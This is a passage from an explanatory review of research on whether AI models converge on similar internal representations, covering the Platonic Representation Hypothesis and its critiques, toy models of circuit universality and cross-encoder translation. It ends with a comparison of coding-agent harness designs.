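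The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

### The argument for a shared endpoint

A rising trend doesn't have to lead anywhere in particular, so Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that certain models would end up with the same representation. They imagine a world made up of separate events, which a learner observes through pictures or text. The learner sees two observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from random moments. What it needs to know about observations a and b is their pointwise mutual information:

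PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose there is thunder 1% of the time and rain 10% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would occur together 0.1% of the time and their PMI would be 0. If they occur together 0.8% of the time, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is about 2.1.

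The ideal learner represents its observations so that the similarity of any two equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, two pictures occur together as often as their matching captions do. A learner that sees only pictures and a learner that reads only text would then learn the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues worked out one arrangement of colours from how often different colours appear near each other in photographs, and another from language models' representations of colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

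"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that its argument strictly holds only if pictures and captions carry the same information. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and a photograph can't easily convey the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper predicts that models will become similar only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information. In a small test, more detailed captions made the language models more similar to the vision models.

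### Two measures of similarity

Researchers compare two models' representations by giving both models a matched set of items, such as pictures and their captions, and comparing how each model arranges the items relative to one another. They can't compare the models' internal numbers one by one. One vision model in these studies encodes a picture as 768 numbers, while one language model encodes a caption as 3,200, and the first number in one has no special connection to the first number in the other.

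Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarity of every pair of items. For each model, researchers make a table of these similarities and centre it by subtracting the row and column averages. If Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the centred similarities of items i and j in the two models, then

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers all the entries in the table. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size. It is called a global measure because distant pairs count as well as close ones.

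The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the items closest to each other. Researchers find each item's k nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the fraction that the two models share. The score is this fraction averaged over all items.

Suppose there are five items, k is 2 and, for simplicity, each model encodes an item as a single number. The vision model puts the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the horse at 3, the cart at 7 and the car at 8. The language model puts the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the car at 5, the cart at 7 and the horse at 8, perhaps because people often write about horses and carts together.

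| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog, horse | Dog, car | 1 |
| Dog | Cat, horse | Cat, car | 1 |
| Horse | Dog, cat | Cart, car | 0 |
| Cart | Car, horse | Horse, car | 2 |
| Car | Cart, horse | Cart, horse | 2 |

The models share six of the ten neighbours, so the score is 0.6, which is barely better than chance. Shuffling the captions would give each of an item's two neighbours in the vision model a 2 in 4 chance of also being a neighbour in the language model, for an average score of 0.5.

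With k neighbours and n items, the chance level is k/(n − 1), because an item can't be its own neighbour. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, so their chance level was about 0.01. Their highest score was about 16 times that, but still far below 1.

CKA has a chance level too. In the five-item example CKA is 0.45, and shuffling the captions would give 0.25 on average.

Huh and colleagues argued for comparing nearest neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. That is reasonable, but they turned to this measure after CKA showed only a very weak trend, which gave less support to their hypothesis.

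### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can get higher similarity scores without having more similar representations.

A model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each item, can inflate CKA. When wide models are tested on few items, even unrelated ones can look similar. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the size of this effect. If two unrelated models each spread 1,024 items evenly over 100 independent directions, their average CKA is about 0.1. With 500 directions, it is about 0.5. Width doesn't affect the chance level of the nearest-neighbour score, which depends only on the number of neighbours (k) and the number of items (n).

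The other reason is that a model processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own representation. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For two models with 24 and 32 layers, that means 768 comparisons. The more comparisons researchers make, the higher the highest score will tend to be by chance alone.

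Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data:

1. They compare every pair of layers using the correct pictures and captions, and keep the highest score.
2. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, compare all the layers again and keep the highest score. The shuffle is the same for every layer.
3. They repeat the shuffle many times, which shows how high the best score can get by chance.
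4. They set a threshold at the level that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time.
5. They subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by the difference between the maximum possible score and the threshold. Anything below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

For example, suppose a pair of small models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of large models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.22 for the small models and 0.17 for the large ones, so the large models seemed more similar only because their chance level was higher.

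Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

The better models therefore agreed more about which items were neighbours. A version of CKA that focuses on short distances showed no similarity after the correction, so the models did not agree about how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker one, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models.

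### Is global convergence ruled out?

A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it isn't zero. Gröger and colleagues also caution that they are assessing the evidence for convergence, not proving whether it happens.

Shi and colleagues found that the correction itself can remove a real trend. The threshold tends to be set by the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the models are most similar. In the first LLaMA family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In another family, Pythia, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they studied.

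Shi and colleagues also found that the result can depend on how researchers process the representations before comparing them. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme values and then scaled each representation to the same length. When Shi and colleagues did the same with the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, both measures rose with model size, with correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours. When they scaled the lengths without limiting extreme values, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. This is a serious problem for both hypotheses, since a minor technical choice can reverse even the trend in shared neighbours. But each family contains only a few sizes of model, so none of these correlations is very reliable.

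*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that only local structure converges. The researchers linked all the items in each model into a single network, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible, and counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction, better models shared more links. The trend weakened when the shared links also had to have similar lengths. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

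The links may be less global than they seem, because a network of this kind always connects each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were these nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more often in larger models.

### What happens in a larger collection?

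With 1,024 varied pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The collection might contain only a few cars, for example, so any two models that recognise cars would place the same ones closest to a given car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would still agree in larger collections by comparing the vision model DINOv2 with a language model from the OpenLLaMA family.

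| Collection | Score with k = 10 | Score with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The score fell because keeping k at 10 makes the test stricter as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items, but less than 0.0001% of 15 million. In the larger collection, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model can find captions that name the same make of car, and both choices make sense. When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to 1% of the collection, the score stayed about the same as the collection grew.

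A stricter test might lower the score for any two models, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models that take the same kind of input. With k = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size up to a million items. Scores for pairs of vision models also fell much less as the collection grew than scores for a vision model paired with a language model.

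Shi and colleagues found a similar difference using up to 16,384 pictures. Each time they doubled the collection, the score for vision and language models fell by about a third, compared with about 14% for pairs of vision models and less than 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. They attribute the fall that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the test making a finer comparison. That doesn't fully account for the fall, because some pairs of models do agree at the finer level.

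The score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, so the vision and language models have something in common. But Koepke and colleagues point out that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail. So a score far above chance can show that models are related without showing that they are converging on the same representation.

Part of the disagreement may come from the test itself. Many good captions can fit the same picture, and vice versa. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions per picture or more pictures per caption, the nearest-neighbour score fell. They regard this as a limitation of the measure.

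### Broad categories and fine details

Koepke and colleagues also examined whether the trend that Huh and colleagues reported continues in newer models. They tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pictures and captions. Similarity to DINOv2 levelled off among the newer models when they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued when they ranked them by tests of text prediction and common sense. They did not test what happens when vision models and language models improve together.

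Researchers compared vision and language models using ImageNet pictures, which are sorted into 1,000 categories, and captions of up to 500 words. They compared each pair of models by ranking the distances between items, and used the similarity between good vision models as a benchmark. By this measure, the similarity between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the benchmark. It was 83–92% on CKA, which mostly reflects the broad layout of the representations.

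Longer captions made the representations of language and vision models more similar, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Language models represented the details in captions much as other language models did, and vision models were similarly consistent about the details in pictures. Noise and insufficient description therefore don't fully explain the remaining difference between the two kinds of model. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds share broad categories but organise the details differently.

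In the paper's own results, though, vision and language models reached 77–85% of the benchmark when pictures were compared only with others in the same category, so the models share some of the finer structure within categories.

Vision and language models both work well even though they organise details differently, so neither needs the other's detailed representation. They may still both need the same broad categories. Similarly, the repeated evolution of streamlined bodies is evidence that the general shape is necessary, but not that any particular details are.

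### Two meanings of "local"

Gröger and colleagues found that local similarity remained after their correction, while Koepke and colleagues found that local similarity collapsed. The two groups mean different things by "local". Gröger and colleagues call the nearest-neighbour score local because it ignores distant pairs. Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse comparison, and that the remaining similarity reflects only broad categories.

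Both findings can be true. Shared neighbours do follow the language models' ability more closely than CKA does after the correction, but this evidence comes from neighbourhoods that contain about 1% of the collection. When Koepke and colleagues used only the ten nearest neighbours in a collection of a million, better language models were no more similar to the vision model than weaker ones were. The trend returned when they used the nearest 1%. "Coarse neighbourhoods" therefore describes what the models share more accurately than "local neighbourhoods" does.

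Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply to either critique. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the four original researchers, for discussing their disagreements openly. Isola told *Quanta Magazine*, in comments reproduced by (Roughly) Daily, that half the research community thinks the hypothesis is obvious and the other half thinks it is obviously wrong. The 2024 paper anticipated one of the criticisms by predicting that missing information would limit the similarity between representations of pictures and text, but it left open whether that limit would matter in practice.

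### Shared data or shared reality?

Even if models converged completely, they might be converging on the habits of the people who produced their data. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics of the original argument, but rejects the comparison with Plato. In that argument, models converge on a statistic about which observations occur together, and the mathematics doesn't require this statistic to describe an ideal reality behind the observations.

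Suppose cartoonists often draw penguins beside igloos, and people write captions for the cartoons. A vision model trained on the drawings and a language model trained on the captions would both learn to represent penguins as close to igloos, although wild penguins don't live near the Arctic peoples who built igloos. The models would agree because their training data shared a subject, so their agreement would be evidence about the cartoons.

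Huh and colleagues could answer that "reality" means the probabilities of the events that produce the data. If each event has exactly one picture and one caption, the data have the same statistics as the events. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so real data are a very uneven record of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, in which models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. In *some thoughts on the platonic representation*, segyges reports that one of the original researchers said the theory merely reminded them of Plato's cave and that they did not mean to endorse Platonism as a whole.

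### A test with galaxies

Researchers can check models' representations against astronomical data instead of captions. Different telescopes record the same galaxies in different ways, and astronomers have separate estimates of properties such as a galaxy's mass and distance.

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models on images of galaxies and on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. Most of the models had learned from ordinary pictures, with no special training in astronomy. Larger models generally contained more information about the galaxies' physical properties. Models that did better on physics also shared more neighbours after the permutation correction, including in comparisons between images and spectra. CKA showed no such relationship. These results support the Aristotelian hypothesis better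 than the Platonic one.

In *Gestalt* (2026), Smith and Sourav treated each model as a noisy view of a common structure and combined the representations of 22 models. The combination did better than every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' properties and shapes. We would expect this if the models shared a structure and their errors partly cancelled out, but also if each model had picked up something the others had missed. The combination improved when the models in it were more varied, which fits either explanation.

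A stricter test is whether a rule learned from one telescope's images works on another's. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) examined how 36 models represented the same galaxies in observations from different telescopes. In all 139 comparisons, at least one layer showed more shared neighbours than expected by chance, even after a correction for searching through the layers. Larger models' representations were no more similar than those of smaller models.

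They then trained simple rules to predict redshift, a measure of how much a galaxy's light has stretched on its way to Earth, which astronomers use to estimate distance. They scored the rules with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. When the training and test images came from the same telescope, the average R² was 0.50. When they came from different telescopes, every score was negative, with a median of −1.43.

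Both results can be true. If we turn a map of Europe upside down, every city keeps the same neighbours, but the rule that cities near the top are colder now gives the wrong answer. In the same way, a model can group the same galaxies together in two sets of images while storing their redshifts in different directions. Duraphe and colleagues did not allow any adjustment between the two sets, so a suitable rotation might still make the rules work. Their test does show that two representations can share neighbours without being interchangeable.

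## What causes models to form similar representations?

Two models may represent pictures or sentences in similar ways because both learned the same structure in the world, because they learned from some of the same data, or because training rewarded them for the same thing. They may also share an architecture or have started from the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Published models often share several of these, so comparing them can't show which ones cause the similarity. To find out, researchers have to train models themselves and change one factor at a time.

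### Shared data and shared tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small models on subsets of the same dataset, such as CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Both models in a pair had the same architecture and learned the same categories from the same number of examples, but the proportion of examples they shared varied from none to all. As that proportion grew, the similarity of their representations, measured by CKA, rose steadily, both on pictures like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. Small language models trained on simple stories or Shakespeare showed the same trend.

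Models don't need to share training examples to develop similar representations. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on separate sets of face photographs still had similar representations. But this is a weak test of whether the models have learned the structure of the world, because when one collection is split in two, the same people chose the pictures in both halves in the same way. If cartoons of penguins with igloos were divided between two models, both could learn the same mistake, that penguins live near igloos. A better test would use two collections with separate origins.

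To vary the training objective, Li and colleagues made images that each showed a shape and a digit in some colour. Both models saw the same images throughout, but the overlap between the labels they learned varied. At the lowest level of overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest level, both learned all three. CKA again rose as the overlap increased.

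The labels also became more detailed as the overlap grew, from 8 or 10 categories to 800. A model that has to tell 800 categories apart must keep track of shape, digit and colour together. The experiment didn't include two models that shared a simple task, such as naming only the shape, so it can't show whether the models became similar because they had the same task or because they had a harder one.

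Li and colleagues measured the strength of these effects by mutual information, which is zero if knowing the overlap doesn't help predict the CKA score. It averaged 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap, and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures measure how predictably CKA rose, not how much, so a small, steady rise would have higher mutual information than a large, erratic one. The experiments also used different images and partly different models. They show that data and task both matter, but not that the task matters more.

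Shi and colleagues found that separately trained models are reliably similar by some measures but not others, depending on the training procedure and objective.

### Similarity before training

An untrained model has random weights and has learned nothing about the world, so it is a useful baseline. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions of them. The untrained models were more similar to one another, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Their nearest-neighbour score was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

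The similarity of untrained models must come from their architecture and from the test, since every model receives the same problems. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the input as well as on the model. Two untrained models may both place two problems close together just because the problems share many words. Shuffling the inputs to correct for chance doesn't remove this similarity, because the shuffled baseline loses the similarity due to wording along with the similarity due to meaning.

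Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and that training makes them less so. The scores do show less overall agreement after training, but trained models might still agree more about what the problems mean. Neither score can distinguish agreement about meaning from overall agreement.

Comparisons of finished models also suggest that architecture affects how similar their representations are. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text only from left to right with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. The three were more similar to one another on CKA than any of them was to FLAN-T5, regardless of which organisation had trained them. But the nearest-neighbour score didn't separate the two architectures, and the four models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't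 isolate the effect of architecture.

### Networks with readable algorithms

Researchers can control much more in small networks that learn a mathematical task, and can sometimes work out the algorithm a network has learned. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used tasks from group theory, the mathematics of operations that combine. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single one that matches their combined effect.

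Mathematicians can write each rearrangement as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks did the same in three steps:

1. The network looks up a matrix for each of the two inputs.
2. It multiplies the matrices.
3. It scores every possible answer by how nearly that answer's inverse would undo the product, and picks the highest.

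For five cards there are six useful families of matrices. The simplest uses a single number, +1 or −1, to record whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. That narrows 120 possible answers to 60, so a network needs another family too. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in the random seeds that set their starting weights. Most used the even-or-odd family and one family of four-by-four matrices. Others used different families or more of them, but none used the six-by-six family.

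They also varied the structure of the problem, which nobody can do with the real world, by training two architectures on seven groups. The features the networks learned depended on the group. On clock arithmetic, for example, the matrices are rotations, and the networks placed the numbers on circles. The structure of the problem therefore determined which families were available, and the starting weights influenced which ones a network learned. Architecture also had an effect, since transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) learned fewer families than simpler networks did.

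Universality is the idea that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, where a circuit is a set of connected features and the weights that link them. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which the same features and circuits appear every time, from a weak form, in which they follow common principles but vary from one network to the next. Their experiments supported only the weak form.

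Even the common principle is disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) reports that another team examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found that they sorted the rearrangements into subsets rather than multiplying matrices.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2 because six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that networks learn two different algorithms for this task. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle.

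The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, this point lies inside the circle in the direction of 7. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, it lies at 1, directly opposite 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its halfway point on the line through 1 and 7. Each of the 12 possible answers has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the nearest line.

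| Sum | Total angle (Clock) | Halfway point (Pizza) | Its distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 420°, the same as 60° | Towards 7 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 60° | At 1 | 1 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 420°, the same as 60° | At the centre | 0 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 360°, the same as 0° | At the centre | 0 |

The last two rows show the weakness of the Pizza algorithm. When two numbers are opposite each other, their halfway point is the centre, which lies on all 12 lines, so the network can't distinguish 10 + 4 from 9 + 3. It gets round this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since numbers opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. Using arithmetic with 59 numbers, Zhong and colleagues found that one Pizza network got 33% of sums right when left with a single circle, 91% with three circles, and 100% when complete.

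One way to tell the algorithms apart is by how strongly a network favours the correct answer. In the Pizza algorithm, this depends on how far the halfway point is from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. In the Clock algorithm, the distance between the numbers has no effect. For one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each main circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

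The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible. In the Pizza algorithm, the two ends of a line stand for the same answer, so it needs only absolute values, which the other parts of a network can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied the strength of attention while keeping the sums the same. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock algorithm, with a sharp change between them. In wider networks, this change occurred at a higher attention strength.

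This experiment tests the effect of architecture under controlled conditions, which comparisons of finished models can't do. It also seemed to refute strong universality, because networks trained on the same data reached perfect accuracy in different ways.

### One algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two algorithms are different. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons that used the same circle, and examined each group as a whole. In both networks, the first layer after attention arranged the pairs of numbers in a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm would. They found the same arrangement in hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

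Another architecture, which at first keeps the two input numbers separate instead of adding their representations, learned a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a projection of the torus, as a shadow is a projection of an object. They suggest that universality may mean networks learn either the same shape or a projection of it.

McCracken and colleagues propose an algorithm general enough to cover all these networks. It resembles a rule for finding a number from its remainders. In the sum 8 + 6, the total of 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2. The networks use a looser method. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several circles together identify it. The number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the size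 of the clock. McCracken and colleagues add that the sorting method found in networks trained on rearrangements fits the same pattern.

The later work makes a good case that Zhong and colleagues overstated the difference between their two networks. But it restores universality partly by describing the algorithm less specifically. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that allows different implementations. A disc and a torus both fit it, as do networks that use different circles, so the template can be universal even if the circuits vary.

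Some networks don't seem to need circles. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers, and only about a third of them met the researchers' strict test for a circular arrangement. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and some of these networks also got every test sum right.

Shared features are therefore better established than shared circuits. A circuit found in one network may also exist in another, but researchers have to check each time, and careful teams have reached opposite conclusions even about these tiny networks. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to large language models, which learn many tasks that allow more than one good answer.

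### Translating without paired examples

An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Different encoders produce lists that look unrelated. Researchers can usually learn to translate between them from pairs of embeddings of the same text, but Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did it without any pairs. They took a million texts for one encoder and a million different texts for the other, then trained a translator to meet several requirements:

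- A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from the other encoder's real embeddings.
- Translating an embedding into the other encoder's space and back should return nearly the original.
- Texts that are close together before translation should be close together afterwards.

This can work only if the two sets of embeddings have a similar overall shape. Similarly, someone could match two unlabelled star charts by their constellations, but not two charts of evenly spaced dots.

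Jha and colleagues then translated embeddings of new texts and looked for the right match among 8,192 candidates. For encoders built on different language models, the closest candidate was the right one 82–100% of the time. Without translation, the success rate was about zero. But training was unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. For the pair of encoders they examined most closely, removing any of the requirements also reduced the success rate to about zero.

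Shared training text might still explain the result. The translator was never given both encoders' representations of the same text, but the encoders themselves had already been trained on text. Four of the five main encoders are based on BERT or RoBERTa, which were both trained on English Wikipedia and the same collection of books. Jha and colleagues used published encoders, so they couldn't vary this overlap, but Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that it would make the encoders more alike.

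Three of the encoders were built on BERT, and they matched one another 99–100% of the time without translation. This seems to result from their common ancestry, so these pairs can't be used to test independent convergence. The useful evidence comes from encoders with different ancestors. Their success rate fell to between 1% and 60% on medical records, which are very unlike the Wikipedia material the translator was trained on. Translation into CLIP, which was trained partly on pictures, succeeded at most 35% of the time.

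Models trained on separate examples can also form similar representations, so shared documents probably aren't the whole explanation. But two encoders trained on different documents could still learn the same habits of English writers. To separate the effect of these habits from that of the world's structure, researchers would have to train encoders from scratch on sources with as little shared history as possible, then try to translate between their representations.

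Other kinds of data can rule out shared text as the cause of similar representations, but they leave other shared causes possible. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies unpaired translation to recordings of different people's brain activity as they look at images. People don't learn to see from a common web archive, but they inherit very similar brains, just as the anoles on different islands inherited similar developmental systems.

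*DuoJEPA* (2026) links models of optical and radar satellite images. A simple rotation fitted to 8,000 matching pairs put the right match among the top ten of 4,000 images about 83% of the time. Radar and ordinary light record the ground by different physical processes, and the pairs need no human-written captions, so this is better evidence that the landscape itself contributes to the similarity. The strictest test would use models trained on different regions.

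### Same behaviour, different internals

Even if the world pushed every model towards the same behaviour, the models could produce it in different ways. Suppose one network stretches part of its representation a hundredfold in one layer and shrinks it again in the next, while an otherwise identical network does neither. Their outputs are identical, but their intermediate representations differ. Usama and Chang cite a mathematical proof that models can behave alike even when their representations are completely dissimilar.

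Kumar and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training tends to produce poorly organised representations, even when the output looks good. They call these representations fractured, because the network stores what should be one piece of information in several disconnected places, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

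Suppose two programs draw the same face, but one stores a single number for the size of both eyes and the other stores a number for each eye. Changing one of these numbers widens both eyes in the first program and only one in the second. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed so far and still respond differently to an intervention. Comparing the outputs of finished models therefore can't establish that they work in the same way. Kumar and colleagues offer their view as a hypothesis, and it remains open how far it applies to the largest models.

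Usama and Chang tested whether language models that represent a problem alike also reason alike. They divided each model's layers at the first point where its activations could be used to predict, better than chance, whether it would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The drop was larger than 0.4 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models.

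Usama and Chang also found that models were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). We wouldn't expect this if models became similar by representing reality correctly. Mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that few methods give the right answer in arithmetic, so successful models have to work in similar ways, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

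There is strong evidence that later layers differ, but weaker evidence that the models reason differently. All the measurements come from the last word or symbol of the problem, before the model has written anything. A model that works through a problem in writing does much of its reasoning after that point. Later layers also prepare the next word, so two models that reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning could differ there because they were about to phrase it differently.

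Usama and Chang also tried to remove the models' shared information about correctness. This changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a broader test, so the models seem to make little use of it. But the shared information was weak to begin with. A rule trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct from its representations was right 66% of the time on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common result.

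## Why do coding agents share a design, and which parts do they need?

Coding agents are easier to compare than trained networks, because people write the harness around the model and have published much of the code. Most harnesses run the same basic loop, in which the model requests an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. If a test fails, for example, the model can read the error message and try again.

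Three studies from 2026 compared the source code of coding agents. Rombaut examined 13 agents, Barbaste and colleagues examined 11, and Dai examined three. Some agents appear in more than one study, so together the studies cover only 20 different agents.

### What the source code has in common

The two larger studies both looked for several of the same features:

| Feature | Rombaut's 13 agents | Barbaste and colleagues' 11 harnesses |
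|---|---|---|
| The main structure is a loop in which the model chooses each step | 7 | 9 |
| A model summarises the history when it gets long | 6 | At least 9 |
| The agent can hand part of a task to sub-agents | 5 | 9 |
| The agent supports MCP, the standard for connecting outside tools | 5 | 8 |

The choice of systems explains part of the gap between the columns. More than half of the agents in Rombaut's study were designed for SWE-bench, a test in which agents try to resolve real bug reports from open-source projects. Most systems in the other study are products for everyday use, which tend to have more features. The counting rule also contributes, because one of the nine harnesses counted as having sub-agents is Earendil's Pi, which leaves them out of its core and offers them only as an example extension.

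Broader descriptions produce more agreement. Rombaut found that every agent whose model chooses the next step can read, search, edit and run code. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, is credited with all four abilities because its single tool runs shell commands. Any agent with access to a shell would qualify, so the agreement is very weak evidence about how to design an agent's tools.

Barbaste and colleagues describe seven subsystems that all 11 harnesses implement: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety, coordination of several agents, and ways to add extensions. They count a subsystem as implemented even if the designer deliberately left it out, so mini-SWE-agent counts as having all seven although it can't coordinate several agents. This makes the seven subsystems a list of questions that every designer has to answer. Barbaste and colleagues also say that all 11 use some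 version of the same loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and action. Yet Aider, one of the 11, has no loop of tool calls. Its user chooses the files, the model writes its changes as text, and the harness sends back any errors for the model to correct, up to three times by default.

The details vary much more. Between them, the 11 harnesses edit files in eight different ways, and Rombaut's 13 agents handle a long history in seven.

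Dai's three harnesses are a better test in one respect, because their developers started from opposed philosophies. LangChain's DeepAgents came with many ready-made features, Pi with as few as possible, and DeepSeek's DSH makes everything a replaceable plugin, including the loop. Dai found five elements in all three:

- The loop is small, easy to read or borrowed from a library, so no team relies on it to stand out.
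- The harness adds to the session record without overwriting it, and can replay it later.
- The harness stores the quirks of particular models as data.
- The prompt lists the names and short descriptions of further instructions, and the model opens the full text only when it needs to.
- Developers can replace or extend parts at clearly defined points.

The projects have also moved towards this design over time. DeepAgents has been removing built-in instructions, while Pi has added features that its developers once rejected, such as summaries of long histories. A team that gives up its stated principles probably has a practical reason, so these changes are better evidence than three similar designs at one moment.

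But the elements are loosely defined. A small loop and a borrowed loop both satisfy the first, and DeepAgents only partly satisfies the second because it rewrites messages when it recovers from an interruption. Dai also drew up the list from DeepAgents and Pi, so DSH was the only system left to test it on.

### How the designs spread

Dai separates three routes to agreement: parallel discovery, diffusion and direct reuse.

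The session record is Dai's main example of parallel discovery. Pi's developers wanted to recover from crashes, while DeepAgents' developers wanted to reduce the overhead of saving the agent's state. Their different motives suggest that the design is useful for more than one purpose, but they don't prove that the teams worked independently, because a team can borrow a solution for a different problem.

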